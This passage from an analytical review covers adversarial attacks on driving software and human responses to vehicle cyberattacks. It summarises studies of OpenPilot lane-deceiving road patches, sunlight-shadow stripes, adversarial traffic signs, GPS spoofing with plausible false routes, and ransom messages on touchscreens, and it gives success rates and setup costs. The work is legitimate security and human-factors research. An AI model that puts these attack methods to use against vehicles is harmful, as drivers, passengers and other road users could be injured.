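However, his evidence comes from ordinary dirt, whereas an attacker designs a pattern to mislead the software. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how random and designed changes to recorded driving images affected the vision model from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners install in ordinary cars. When the car ahead was within 20 meters, random noise changed the model's distance estimate by an average of 0.3 meters, while the most effective designed pattern changed it by more than 34 meters. An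 attacker can control these digital changes more precisely than a printed patch, but the results show that software that copes with ordinary flaws can fail on designed ones.

A driver who mistakes the patch for ice and takes over the steering avoids the harm, but the patch remains a danger to others. Similarly, a doctor who disconnects a hacked insulin pump because he thinks it is broken protects his patient but leaves others at risk.

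### Whether drivers say they would take over

The teams that design these attacks often test whether drivers would notice them, since a Level 2 driver who takes over early enough defeats the attack.

Sato and colleagues designed a patch that looks like a road repair covered in gray dirt, with the real lane lines still visible on it. They tested it digitally on recorded drives with OpenPilot. In at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios, the patch made OpenPilot steer the car out of its lane, in about 0.9 seconds on average. They assumed that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. On that assumption, even an attentive driver who waits for the car to swerve would react too late, so he would have to recognize the patch by its appearance and take over before the car swerves.

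Sato's team showed still images to 100 people with driving experience, recruited online. The images showed the view from the driver's seat at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane. At each moment, participants said whether they would take over driving. The patches had three levels of visible dirt, and a clean patch was included for comparison. Participants thought the survey was about road surfaces, not security.

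In the attack described in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026), sunlight passes through two slits in a canopy on private land and forms two bright stripes inside the canopy's shadow on the road. Lane-detection software can mistake these stripes for lane markings, even though the attacker leaves nothing on the road. The researchers told 60 people that the study was about driving in different weather, then showed them simulated drives and asked them to press the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal.

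In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in the driver's seat of a parked car fitted with OpenPilot. The team's attack alters the camera feed, so the road outside looks normal. For comparison, they showed participants an image of an earlier paper's physical patch, a large printed pattern for the back of a truck.

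| What people saw | Would take over, or pressed the key | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dirtiest patch, 2.5 to 3 seconds before the car leaves its lane | Under 20% | Under 15% (clean patch) |
| Two less dirty patches, at the same moments | Under 15% | About the same (clean patch) |
| Shadow stripes on a clear day | 20% | 14% |
| Shadow stripes on a wet road | 15% | Not given |
| Large printed patch on a truck | 80% | Not given |

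The dirt alarmed few participants. The two less dirty patches seemed no more worrying than a clean one 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, the last moment when a driver with average reactions could prevent it. Even at one second before, fewer than 25% of participants said they would take over because of the dirtiest patch.

In the shadow study, participants missed the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and in 85% on a wet road. These rates mean little without knowing how often participants pressed the key to raise an alert when there were no stripes, which was in 14% of trials on a clear day. If all 60 people watched both clear-day videos, about 12 pressed the key with the stripes there and about eight without them. Some of the 12 may therefore have been reacting to something else.

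In addition, the first rate counts only key presses made while the stripes were visible, but the second counts any press during the video. People may therefore have noticed the stripes somewhat more often than the difference of six percentage points suggests.

The truck patch shows that drivers do react to an object that looks strange enough. With 30 participants, the true share of drivers who would take over could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%. It is also unclear how many would have taken over behind a truck with an ordinary advertisement. Still, an attacker who wants to avoid a reaction has reason to prefer dirt and shadows.

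### Why real drivers may behave differently

All these tests asked people to look, which probably made them more suspicious than drivers on a familiar road. A commuter answering messages on the motorway may never see the patch. Saying "I would take over" is also easier than doing it, as in the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, so the studies may overstate how many drivers would take over in time.

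Other features of the tests could have the opposite effect. People looking at a still image see no motion, and people watching a video can't feel the steering wheel turn. Participants also faced no real danger to make them cautious. Sato's team accepted only people who wouldn't have taken over on the unaltered road. That made sense for studying an attack on people who like using lane centering, but it excluded the most cautious drivers.

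In the shadow videos, the car moved along an empty street at 8 to 10 km/h. This gave viewers far more time to study the stripes than at normal speed, but it may have made the scene look harmless. Most participants were in their twenties. The researchers excluded anyone who had guessed the purpose of the study, a sensible precaution that may have removed the people most alert to attacks.

A team that invents an attack also has a conflict of interest, because it wants drivers to overlook the attack and it chooses the scene, the brightness of the pattern and the comparison. Zhou and colleagues had the opposite incentive with the truck patch. It came from someone else's attack, so a high takeover rate made their own, less visible method look better. Zhang and colleagues had less at stake because they borrowed both of their attacks from other teams. This is one reason to give their survey more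 weight, although it measured beliefs rather than driving.

A better test would put people in a driving simulator, let them get used to a reliable car, and then place a patch on the road without warning. Researchers could count how many drivers kept the car in its lane and ask afterward what they had noticed. Zhang and colleagues recommend a simulator study for similar reasons. The existing tests are good evidence that people seldom see dirt or light on the road as a reason to take over, but their percentages don't estimate how many drivers would crash.

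### Whether the attacks work on cars people can buy

How much a driver needs to worry also depends on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving conditions. Sato and colleagues recount that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane. However, the Tencent test took place on a stretch of road without lane lines, where Autopilot isn't designed to work.

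Broader tests have been less alarming. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, against published attacks that hide signs from software, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. However, they worked every time against certain functions of certain cars, so the low average doesn't mean that every car is safe.

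The cars' memory may explain many of the failures. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign therefore has to keep the software from detecting it even once, while a single false detection is enough to make the software register a sign that isn't there.

Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack with a 95% chance of hiding the sign each time will keep it hidden all 20 times in only 36% of cases (0.95²⁰). An attack with only a 5% chance of creating a false sign each time will succeed at least once in 64% of cases. These numbers are invented, and real camera frames are not independent, but the example shows how an attack that does well in the laboratory can fail on the road while one that seems weak can work.

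A newer test of false signs fits this explanation. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that software recognizes as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The pictures worked 97% of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands.

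In those tests, success meant that the false sign appeared on the car's display, not that the car braked. The team did cause unnecessary emergency stops in every trial, but on a research platform for testing automated driving. In a car that only displays speed limits, a driver can ignore a false one. If a car adjusts its speed to the signs it reads, a false limit of 5 km/h on a motorway could make it slow down suddenly, and the car behind might hit it.

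The evidence on steering is more limited. Sato and colleagues drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot past cardboard boxes at about 45 km/h. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials under attack. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in only five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The team fed false lane data directly into the software rather than laying a patch on the road.

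*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested a real canopy in real sunlight. A Honda Civic fitted with a device running OpenPilot followed the resulting stripes into cardboard barriers, and the setup cost less than $250. However, the test lane was less than half as wide as a standard American highway lane. The attack also needs bright sun at the right angle. The paper calculates that in five American cities, a canopy would have suitable light for between about 2% and 17% of daylight hours, depending on the city and the canopy's height. Tracking lanes over several frames let the software reject 58.5% to 68% of the false markings that had previously fooled it.

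Both steering tests used OpenPilot, so they don't show how carmakers' own built-in systems would respond. Even between versions of OpenPilot, a patch designed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers, and in 2021 Xiong and colleagues knew of no real attack on an autonomous vehicle. The danger to a particular driver depends heavily on his car's software, which he has no practical way to test. Published results may not help him either, because Wang and colleagues chose not to name the four brands they tested.

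## Hacked displays, navigation and vehicle controls and how drivers respond

A driver can still see where his lane goes despite a dirty patch. It is harder for him to judge what the car is doing during an attack from inside it, because the attacker can change the speed reading, map and warnings he would use to check. Security researchers have shown that such access is possible. The master's thesis *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) recounts that one team disabled the theft alarm of a Mitsubishi and another drained the battery of an electric Nissan through its phone app. Tencent's researchers took control of a Tesla's steering while the car was parked or using adaptive cruise control.

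Few experiments have exposed drivers to this kind of attack, and most of those tampered with what drivers saw rather than with the steering or brakes.

### Where drivers look

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a ransom message with a fault that gave no warning. The study recruited 38 volunteers, but one dropped out with simulator sickness. Before driving, the volunteers typed their name, email address and a password into the car's touchscreen. Each then made three 12-minute trips in a simulated Level 3 car, which drove itself along a motorway while they did a word search on paper.

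One trip had no failure. On another, the turn signals on the touchscreen and dashboard did not light up as the car overtook, an ordinary malfunction that had led to a Tesla recall. On the third, a message appeared on the touchscreen as the car began to overtake. It showed the driver's name and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data that the attacker had supposedly encrypted. The car drove equally well on all three trips and never prompted the driver to take over.

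Nearly half the drivers looked at the ransom message for more than 12 seconds, according to *The notorious B.I.T* (2023), a paper on eye movements in this experiment. At about 61 mph, a typical speed on these trips, a car covers more than 300 meters in that time. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road, but the message is a poor place to look when someone may have hacked the car, because it can't show whether the car is still steering properly.

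Most drivers didn't notice the missing turn signals. They were busy with the word search, and nothing prompted them to look at the dashboard.

Other experiments suggest that good warnings can get drivers to look back at the road. *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (Ban and Jeon, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which F. Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on a Level 2 car, including false emergency sirens, altered dashboard messages and unintended lane changes. Drivers who got clear visual and auditory warnings looked at the screen and the road more often and braked sooner. When the manipulation was silent, drivers kept their eyes on other tasks for longer and responded late or not at all.

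### What drivers think is happening

In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes*, Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) analyzed how the drivers described the ransom message afterward. Some called it spam or a glitch, while others recognized it as a hack. Some couldn't tell whether the problem affected only the touchscreen or the driving system too, and some weren't sure the car would let them take over. One dismissed the matter as "the carmaker's problem, not mine," but the drivers as a group worried more about control of the car than about their data.

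Another driver avoided tapping the screen, believing that people only get hacked if they tap on a link. Avoiding links is sensible with email, but an attacker who can put a message on a car's touchscreen already has access to at least part of the car's software. The driver can't tell from the message how far that access goes.

Drivers may also mistake an attack for a fault. *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously*, Peterman's Colorado State University article about Aliebrahimi's research, reports that some participants believed the car itself had a problem. Others failed to respond because they hardly knew such attacks were possible. Aliebrahimi also describes an earlier experiment with ten people, in which the horn sounded for no reason, an engine warning came on and the driver lost control of the car. The participants knew little about attacks on vehicles and thought one was unlikely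 to happen to them. Only half pulled over for the engine warning.

Drivers who stop are equally safe whether they think the car is broken or suspect a hacker. What they suspect matters more if they keep driving. A driver who thinks the speedometer is faulty may check the speed on the navigation screen, but an attack could have affected that screen too, so a driver who suspects one should judge speed by the surrounding traffic.

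### Whether drivers take over

Nine drivers in Payre and colleagues' experiment took over after the ransom message and six after the turn signals failed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On trips for which the software recorded data, 73% of drivers let the car keep driving after the ransom message and 81% after the turn-signal failure.

Only one of the six drivers who took over after the turn-signal failure reported noticing it. The other five may have been uneasy about the overtaking itself, although nobody took over when the car overtook on the trip without a failure. Some of them may have sensed that something was missing without being able to say what.

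The ransom message had a clearer effect on the word search, which 24 drivers resumed afterward, compared with 32 after the turn-signal failure. Some drivers therefore seem to have become more watchful while still letting the car drive.

After the ransom message, the steering wheel angle varied about three times as much for drivers who took over as for those who left the automation on. Some of this difference would occur without an attack, since people rarely steer as smoothly as a simulated car, but the experiment had no trip with only manual driving for measuring how much. Drivers who took over also went slower, at a median of 57 mph instead of 61, which may have given them more time to cope.

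One driver crashed about four seconds after seeing the message and taking over. That is one crash in nine takeovers, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 50%. The driver would probably have been safer leaving the automation on, since the message hadn't affected it, but had no way to know that.

A driver in this position can ignore the screen, watch the road with his hands near the wheel, and take over if the car starts to drive badly. This takes little effort if the attacker controls only the screen, and it gives him a chance to react if the attacker controls more. It fails if the attacker can also block the driver's steering or braking.

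Drivers who took over trusted the car less than those who didn't, but they gave these ratings after the trip, so low trust could be a reason for taking over or a result of it. Average trust in the car didn't differ significantly between the three trips. However, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that trust fell after both failures, and more after the ransom message. Different questions may explain the disagreement.

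Drivers' willingness to pay the attacker seemed to depend partly on age. Drivers under 33 rated their intention to pay at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.1 for older drivers.

### Noticing a problem without stopping

The ransom message didn't endanger anyone by itself, so leaving the automation on was defensible. Aliebrahimi tested attacks that could cause a crash if the driver did nothing. Twenty people aged 21 to 48 supervised a simulated Level 2 car on four drives of about four minutes each. They knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but they didn't know the experiment was about cyberattacks. A different attack happened near the end of each drive, and the order of the drives was random.

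| Attack | What happened | Noticed, out of 20 | Stopped, out of 20 | Noticed but didn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | A flashing light blocked the driver's view and blinded the car's sensors | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| Altered stop sign | Stickers kept the car from recognizing the sign | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Instrument panel | The panel repeatedly went dark and came back on | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Traffic lights | The lights at a busy junction changed between red and green every two seconds | 19 | 14 | 6 |

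Drivers noticed something unusual in 72 of the 80 drives but stopped in only 32 of those 72. Across all 80 drives, they braked without stopping in eight and changed lanes in one. They didn't react in 34, and nine crashes followed.

"Noticed" means that the driver chose the right answer to a multiple-choice question after the drive. For the stop sign, the options included a physical change to the sign, an animal by the road and a broken traffic light. Some drivers may have guessed, or remembered the stickers only when they saw them listed. The question also didn't mention an attack, so a right answer doesn't show that the driver suspected one.

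Three people who hadn't noticed the stickers still stopped the car at the sign, apparently because they saw that it wasn't going to stop by itself.

Drivers over-relied on the car most clearly when the bright light flashed. Seven drivers noticed the light but let the car continue even though they couldn't see the road properly. The car would hit a pedestrian after about 30 seconds of flashing unless the driver stopped it, so these drivers had time to act. They also had good reason to doubt that the car's sensors could detect the road any better than they could.

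Ignoring the instrument panel was more reasonable. Aliebrahimi treats a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks, but stopping in traffic because the dashboard is flickering could cause a crash. It might be better to drive on and stop somewhere safe, but the short drives gave participants little opportunity to do so.

Drivers were most likely to stop when they faced a familiar danger, such as a junction where the lights made no sense. This fits the prediction that people take more care when an error would do more harm. But the attacks also differed in how visible they were and in what the driver could do about them, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to the potential harm.

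### Security knowledge and situation awareness

After the drives, Aliebrahimi asked participants about their knowledge of computer security and compared their answers with their situation awareness scores. These scores came from four questions asked after each drive, such as what color the vehicle behind was or where a pedestrian would be in a moment. Participants who knew the term "spoofing" (using a false identity or signal) scored higher in the instrument-panel and traffic-light drives. Those who considered encryption important scored higher in the stop-sign drive.

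This is weak evidence that security knowledge protects drivers. The thesis reports 28 comparisons between survey answers and awareness scores, seven clearly marked as statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two. But all 28 come from the same 20 people, and for one of the seven, the reported test value is far too small to be significant. One of the survey questions asked how well protected people felt against identity theft, which doesn't measure what they knew.

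The thesis doesn't test whether drivers with more security knowledge were more likely to stop. A driver who knows what spoofing is and remembers the color of the car behind may still let their own car run a stop sign. According to Ban and Jeon, a 2023 article by Aliebrahimi and her supervisor, Erika Miller, also found that drivers with greater security awareness took over sooner. Ban and Jeon describe the car as Level 3, but the thesis describes a Level 2 car and gives no takeover times, so the claim about speed needs confirmation.

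### Messages about safety and messages about privacy

Ban and Jeon varied task criticality. They put 45 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulated Level 4 car, which drove itself at 55 mph. Fifteen had nothing to do, 15 typed on a laptop resting on their knees, and 15 typed while playing a spoken word game. After nearly two minutes, a message of about 25 words appeared on the touchscreen with a beep. The participants then had 30 seconds to respond by pressing a pedal.

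Each participant saw six messages on separate drives. Three concerned matters unrelated to safety:

- a wrong driver's name and phone model
- old text messages that the car had sent again
- a false 45-minute delay

The other three were supposed to be about safety:

- a false speed reading of 60 mph
- a changed destination
- a frozen touchscreen

The car itself drove normally throughout.

Situation awareness was much lower in the groups with side tasks. Ban and Jeon measured it by pausing two of the six drives without warning and asking drivers what was on the road, what it meant and what would happen next.

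| Measure | No side task | Typing | Typing and word game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, out of 100 | 84 | 29 | 30 |
| Average time to press the pedal | 3.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Overall workload rating, out of 100 | 32 | 42 | 41 |

At 55 mph, a car travels about 20 meters in the extra 0.8 seconds. Adding the word game to the typing did not significantly change awareness or response time, perhaps because typing already kept people from following the road.

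The difference in awareness is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the difference in response time is less certain because the statistical test appears to treat 270 pedal presses from only 45 people as independent. The workload ratings may partly reflect the side task, since participants gave them after the whole drive.

The word game did affect where people looked after the message. Participants who were only typing spent a larger share of their time looking at the road and the touchscreen than those with no side task. Those who were also playing the word game looked less at the touchscreen and more at the laptop than either of the other groups. The more tasks people had, the less they looked at the dashboard.

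Before the message, both groups with side tasks reportedly looked at the road for longer than the group without one, yet knew much less about it. Ban and Jeon suggest that these participants looked without taking in what they saw. That can happen, but the paper's results and discussion contradict each other about who looked at the touchscreen more before the attack, so the gaze data from this phase don't firmly support an explanation.

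Whether the message concerned safety had no significant effect on awareness, gaze or response time. It affected only the effort participants reported, which was higher for safety messages. The size of the increase is unclear because one table in the paper gives about 3 points out of 100, while another gives 9 to 15 points, depending on the side task.

These results don't show that drivers disregard the stakes. The awareness questions were about the road, and Ban and Jeon paused the drive just as the message was due to appear, so its content could hardly have changed what participants had noticed by then. As for response time, most adults read about four words a second, so a 25-word message takes about six seconds to read. Participants pressed the pedal after about four seconds, so many probably reacted to the beep before they had finished reading.

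The safety messages also weren't very alarming. A false reading of 60 mph in a car traveling at 55 isn't an emergency, and Ban and Jeon never asked whether participants could tell which messages concerned safety. The only response they recorded was pressing the pedal. All 45 participants pressed it every time, but this shows little about how many would act in their own cars.

Even participants with nothing else to do took longer to respond than the average of about 2.7 seconds in ordinary takeover experiments. A driver who gets a takeover request knows what to do, but one who gets a message about a changed phone name has to work out whether to do anything.

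### Distraction and driving style

An attacker can also harm drivers by distracting them. Ban and Jeon describe a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who compared the effects of distracting attacks on drivers of a simulated Level 2 car with the effects of alcohol. Attacks that demanded a lot of thought made drivers brake later and stray from their lane more. A hacker could therefore cause a crash without tampering with the brakes, by confusing the driver at a bad moment.

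In the Level 2 experiment by F. Zhang and colleagues, drivers who tended to seek thrills reacted faster to attacks and accelerated in a more controlled way afterward, contrary to the expectation that risk-prone drivers would be less careful. Quick reactions may help when the car suddenly changes lanes, but they don't guarantee a good decision when the only sign of trouble is a message. For example, the driver who crashed after the ransom message had also reacted quickly.

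### Following false directions

An attacker who falsifies a car's location can misdirect the driver without distracting them, because the driver may follow the directions. Researchers tested this in 2018, before hands-free driving was common. They recruited 20 people in the United States and 20 in China to deliver packages in a driving game set in Budapest, using a real navigation app on a phone.

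The researchers fed the phone false locations, so the app showed the driver on a different road nearby. They chose a false route whose turns matched the real streets around the driver. When the app told the driver to turn left, there was a street on the left, but it led toward the attacker's destination.

Participants drove the route up to four times, first on a rainy night and last on a clear day, so the attack became easier to spot as they went on. Of the 40 participants, 38 followed the false directions to the wrong place all four times.

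The other two noticed that the app didn't match their surroundings. One was on a highway beside a gas station, but the app showed a local road with no gas station. He then checked the street signs, and the names didn't match either. The second also realized the app showed the wrong kind of road. Both compared the phone with evidence the attacker couldn't change, much like the nurses who took a pulse by hand when their monitors were wrong.

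Nearly everyone had noticed an earlier sign of the attack, which began with the phone losing its GPS signal for about 30 seconds. Participants kept driving and followed the directions again when the signal returned. In interviews, 95% said they had experienced GPS problems before, so losing the signal didn't strike them as suspicious. Half the participants had a background in computer science, but only eight of the 40 could correctly explain how someone might fake a GPS signal.

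The 95% success rate applies to people in an unfamiliar city, with street names in a language that most of them probably couldn't read. A driver on the way home from work would probably notice the first wrong turn. American participants rated their use of navigation at 4.6 out of 10 in familiar places, compared with 7.9 in unfamiliar ones. The participants also steered with a keyboard and mouse, and one remarked that in a game nobody is afraid of red lights or crashes.

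But they were at least watching the road. Someone typing in the back of an automated car would be much less likely to notice that the street signs were wrong.

### Visible and silent attacks compared

Drivers tend to notice visible attacks and miss silent ones, but they don't always respond well to the attacks they notice, such as the ransom message and the flickering instrument panel.

Silent attacks cause trouble mainly when the driver has no reason to check the car's information against anything else. Missing turn signals on the dashboard matter little to a driver who isn't steering, but if the outside lights have failed too, the people behind him can't tell that the car is about to turn. A false location can take him miles off course. In both cases, a warning would help only if the car could detect the attack and display the warning somewhere the attacker hadn't compromised.

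An attacker could also combine the two kinds, for example by putting a ransom message on the touchscreen to distract the driver while changing the route or the speed limit. None of the experiments tested such a combination.

### What these drivers can't show

The ransom, instrument-panel, side-task and navigation experiments had 142 participants in total, most of them young. Ban and Jeon's participants were all 35 or younger, as were 37 of the 40 people in the navigation experiment. Only Payre's participants included drivers with several decades of experience. These experiments are too small to show whether older drivers are slower to move their attention from a screen to the road, or more willing to take over because they have driven for longer.

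Repeated attacks are another problem, because participants could expect more after the first one. Ban and Jeon's participants saw six messages in a row, and Aliebrahimi's went through four attacks in one session. A real driver may well face only one attack, and it may come after an hour of uneventful driving instead of two minutes of typing.

Drivers also don't feel afraid in a simulator. Some of Payre's participants said the hacking didn't feel real, which may be why so many left the automation on. Drivers on real roads might take over more often but also steer more abruptly.

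The biggest gap in these experiments is attacks on the vehicle's controls. F. Zhang's experiment included unintended lane changes, and the ten-person experiment included a loss of control, but the four larger experiments left the steering and brakes working. All of Ban and Jeon's participants pressed the brake pedal, which would not stop the car if an attacker had disabled the brakes.

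## How trust changes with the stakes and after an attack

A driver who leaves the automation on after a ransom message may still decide never to buy that make of car again. An attack can therefore change how much people trust a system long after it ends. That change may protect them, or it may harm them by keeping them from using something useful.

### Whether trust follows the stakes

Higher stakes are a reason to check more, but not in themselves a reason to trust less. A doctor with calibrated trust would trust the dosing program equally for doses and follow-up dates if it were equally reliable for both, even though only the doses are worth checking. People answering a questionnaire may not make this distinction, so a low trust rating for a dangerous task can mean either that they think the system will probably fail or that they couldn't accept the consequences if it did.

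Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) had 37 drivers supervise a simulated automated car while doing another task. They varied the car's reliability and, separately, the danger, by making visibility good or poor. Drivers trusted the car more when it was more reliable, but visibility had no significant effect on their trust. Drivers who trusted the car more tended to monitor it less, and this tendency was weaker when visibility was poor. That response is sensible if only the driver has trouble seeing. If fog also impairs the car's cameras, as NHTSA suspects it does in some Teslas, drivers should also trust the car less.

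Georgiana Juravle and colleagues (2020) asked lay people to read hypothetical cases of low-risk and high-risk diseases, each with two diagnoses from human doctors or an AI. Participants trusted diagnoses of high-risk diseases less overall, and were less likely to trust a second opinion from an AI when the disease was high-risk. Some of this may be caution about any serious diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or an AI. The participants were also only imagining an illness, and a frightened patient might rely heavily on the AI's answer or reject it.

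*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, published by Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues in March 2026, offers further tentative evidence from three online experiments. The researchers showed 163 people in Britain an animated journey in a fully self-driving car, then repeated the experiment with 155 people in Britain and 155 in Japan. The car came up behind a bus five times, overtaking the first and third buses and waiting behind the second and fourth. Participants trusted it less after it overtook than after it waited. In the repeat, differences between these four events accounted for about 17% of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained.

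Overtaking is riskier than waiting, so trust may have varied with the stakes. But the car made a good decision each time it waited for oncoming traffic, which could have raised trust even if no one was thinking about risk. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations.

In some of the studies that Fan and colleagues cite, people were more willing to use an AI when errors had serious consequences. In others, people preferred their own judgment for very dangerous work such as surgery or air traffic control. Both preferences can be reasonable. A surgeon may want software to double-check her plan because a mistake could kill the patient, and refuse to let it operate for the same reason.

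### Robotaxi passengers after an attack

An attack gives people a more direct reason to change how much they trust a system. Alam and colleagues had 50 people each ride in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi, along a five-mile route through a digital copy of Coventry, England. Each person took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes, in varying order. One ride was normal. In another, the car changed its route without permission or explanation. In the remaining one, the tablet that passengers used to follow the trip froze, and a message demanded payment to resume it. The attacks came early in some rides and late in others, so that passengers couldn't predict them.

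After each ride, passengers rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rating | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence that personal data are safe | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use such a service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

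Both attacks made every rating significantly worse. After the route change, trust fell by about 1.3 times the standard deviation of trust ratings after a normal ride, a large effect. Perceived safety fell by more than twice its standard deviation.

Passengers felt significantly less safe after the ransom message than after the route change, but their trust did not differ significantly between the two. Alam and colleagues infer that once something has damaged trust, a worse attack does little further damage in the short term. That may be right, but average trust was slightly lower after the ransom message, and 50 people are too few to rule out a small real difference.

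The ratings also don't match how dangerous the attacks are. An attacker who controls the route can take a passenger to any street in the city, which is impossible with control of only the tablet. Yet passengers felt safer after the route change than after the tablet attack, perhaps because they saw no threat on the screen. Alam and colleagues don't report how many passengers recognized the route change as an attack, and some may have taken it for a detour or a navigation error.

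Most of the passengers were under 31, and 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate. The tablet had an emergency button, but the study analyzed only what passengers said about the ride, so it can't show whether a passenger with a trust rating of 2.62 would have used the button to stop the car.

### Why trust recovers slowly

Trust can return quickly after ordinary failures, as it did in Ayoub and colleagues' video experiment, but an attack may affect it for longer. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Lim and colleagues (2024), in which trust fell sharply after a cyberattack and recovered only partly, even though the car then drove without errors.

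The two experiments differed in too many ways to compare directly, but users have a good reason to regain trust more slowly after an attack than after a fault. A ride without problems is strong evidence that a frequent fault has gone but weak evidence that an intruder has, because an intruder can wait before attacking again.

Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 50% chance that the cause of last week's problem is still there. If the cause is a fault that appears on half of all rides, one clean ride lowers that chance to 33%, and ten lower it to about 0.1%. If it is an intruder who acts on one ride in 20, one clean ride lowers the chance only to 49%, and ten lower it to 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a passenger who is still wary after ten clean rides may be judging the risk correctly.

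Payre suggests that cyberattacks could make people actively distrust automated driving, not just be wary of it, since some drivers' ratings were low after the failures in his experiment. But in Alam's study, passengers' average trust after the ransom message was only a little below the middle of the scale, which looks more like doubt than a firm belief that the car would fail them.

### What the company says afterward

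Passengers can learn so little from uneventful rides that they have to depend on what the company tells them. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues tested how much this information matters. Before the journey, participants read a review that gave the car star ratings for ten features, including its readiness for cyberattacks. The cyberattack rating was 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of 5, and the other nine ratings were the same for everyone. As the car reached the fifth bus, its dashboard malfunctioned and an alarm beeped. The researchers explained that this was a cyberattack and showed each participant four statements about the company's response, either all favorable or all unfavorable.

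The table gives results from the first British experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged across the three readiness ratings.

| Rating | Before the journey | After the attack and a good response | After the attack and a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car | 80 | 43 | 25 |
| Trust in the company | 70 | 48 | 18 |
| Agreement that the company was most to blame | Not asked | 56 | 70 |

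Trust fell steeply however the company responded, but much further after a bad response. The repeat experiments in Britain and Japan showed the same pattern. The company's response affected trust in the company more than trust in the car, which makes sense because the statements described the company's behavior.

Every participant read either a good or a bad response, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from good responses restoring trust and how much from bad ones reducing it. A company can't assume that a well-written statement would raise passengers' trust in the car by the full 18 points.

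Participants who read about a bad response also blamed the company more for the attack, even though the response could not have caused it. They may have taken a careless response as a sign that the company had been careless before. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found that the effect on blame largely disappeared once they accounted for how appropriate participants thought the response was. This is only weak evidence about how people reasoned, because the good and bad statements differed mainly in how appropriate they were.

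The readiness rating had weaker and less consistent effects. *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan, 2023) reported a pilot with 54 usable participants, which suggested that readiness affected trust in the car just after the attack. The larger British experiment found no such effect. Some participants said they hadn't understood what "cyber" meant, and on average they ranked it last among the ten features they wanted in a car.

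When the repeat experiments added a short definition of each feature, cyber readiness rose to fifth place in both countries. A higher readiness rating now raised trust in the car before the journey. Just after the attack, trust was about six points higher with the best rating than with the worst. These results suggest that people can use security information, but only if they understand what it refers to.

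After an attack, passengers have better reason to trust the car again if the company reports that engineers have found and closed the intruder's way in than if it only apologizes. An apology shows that the company is sorry, but it is much weaker evidence that the car is safe. If passengers respond equally to both, a company can regain their trust without fixing the car.

### Whether people give up on the technology

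The UNSW news article about this research, *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, claims that most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. The published averages from the first experiment don't support this. Participants rated their likelihood of using self-driving cars in general at an average of 50 out of 100 before the experiment and 43 after it. Given the second average and the spread of answers, at most about 37% of participants could have chosen zero. The article also mentions emerging Australian evidence, which may be more pessimistic.

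Average trust in self-driving cars in general rose from 37 to 41 during the first experiment. It ended at about 47 among people who read about a good response and 35 among those who read about a bad one. The participants had also watched the car handle four buses without trouble, which may have reassured those who started out skeptical.

Trust in the hacked car fell steeply, from 80 after participants read its review to an average of 34 after the attack. But 34 is close to the 37 they gave self-driving cars in general at the start, so the attack may mostly have wiped out the confidence that the review created.

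One company's bad response to an attack also made people less willing to use other companies' cars, in the first experiment and in the repeats. The effect on trust in those cars was clear in the first experiment but narrowly missed statistical significance in the repeats. Avoiding other companies' cars is reasonable if they share the software that the attacker broke into, but otherwise one company's carelessness is weak evidence about its competitors.

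### Attackers who wait for trust to return

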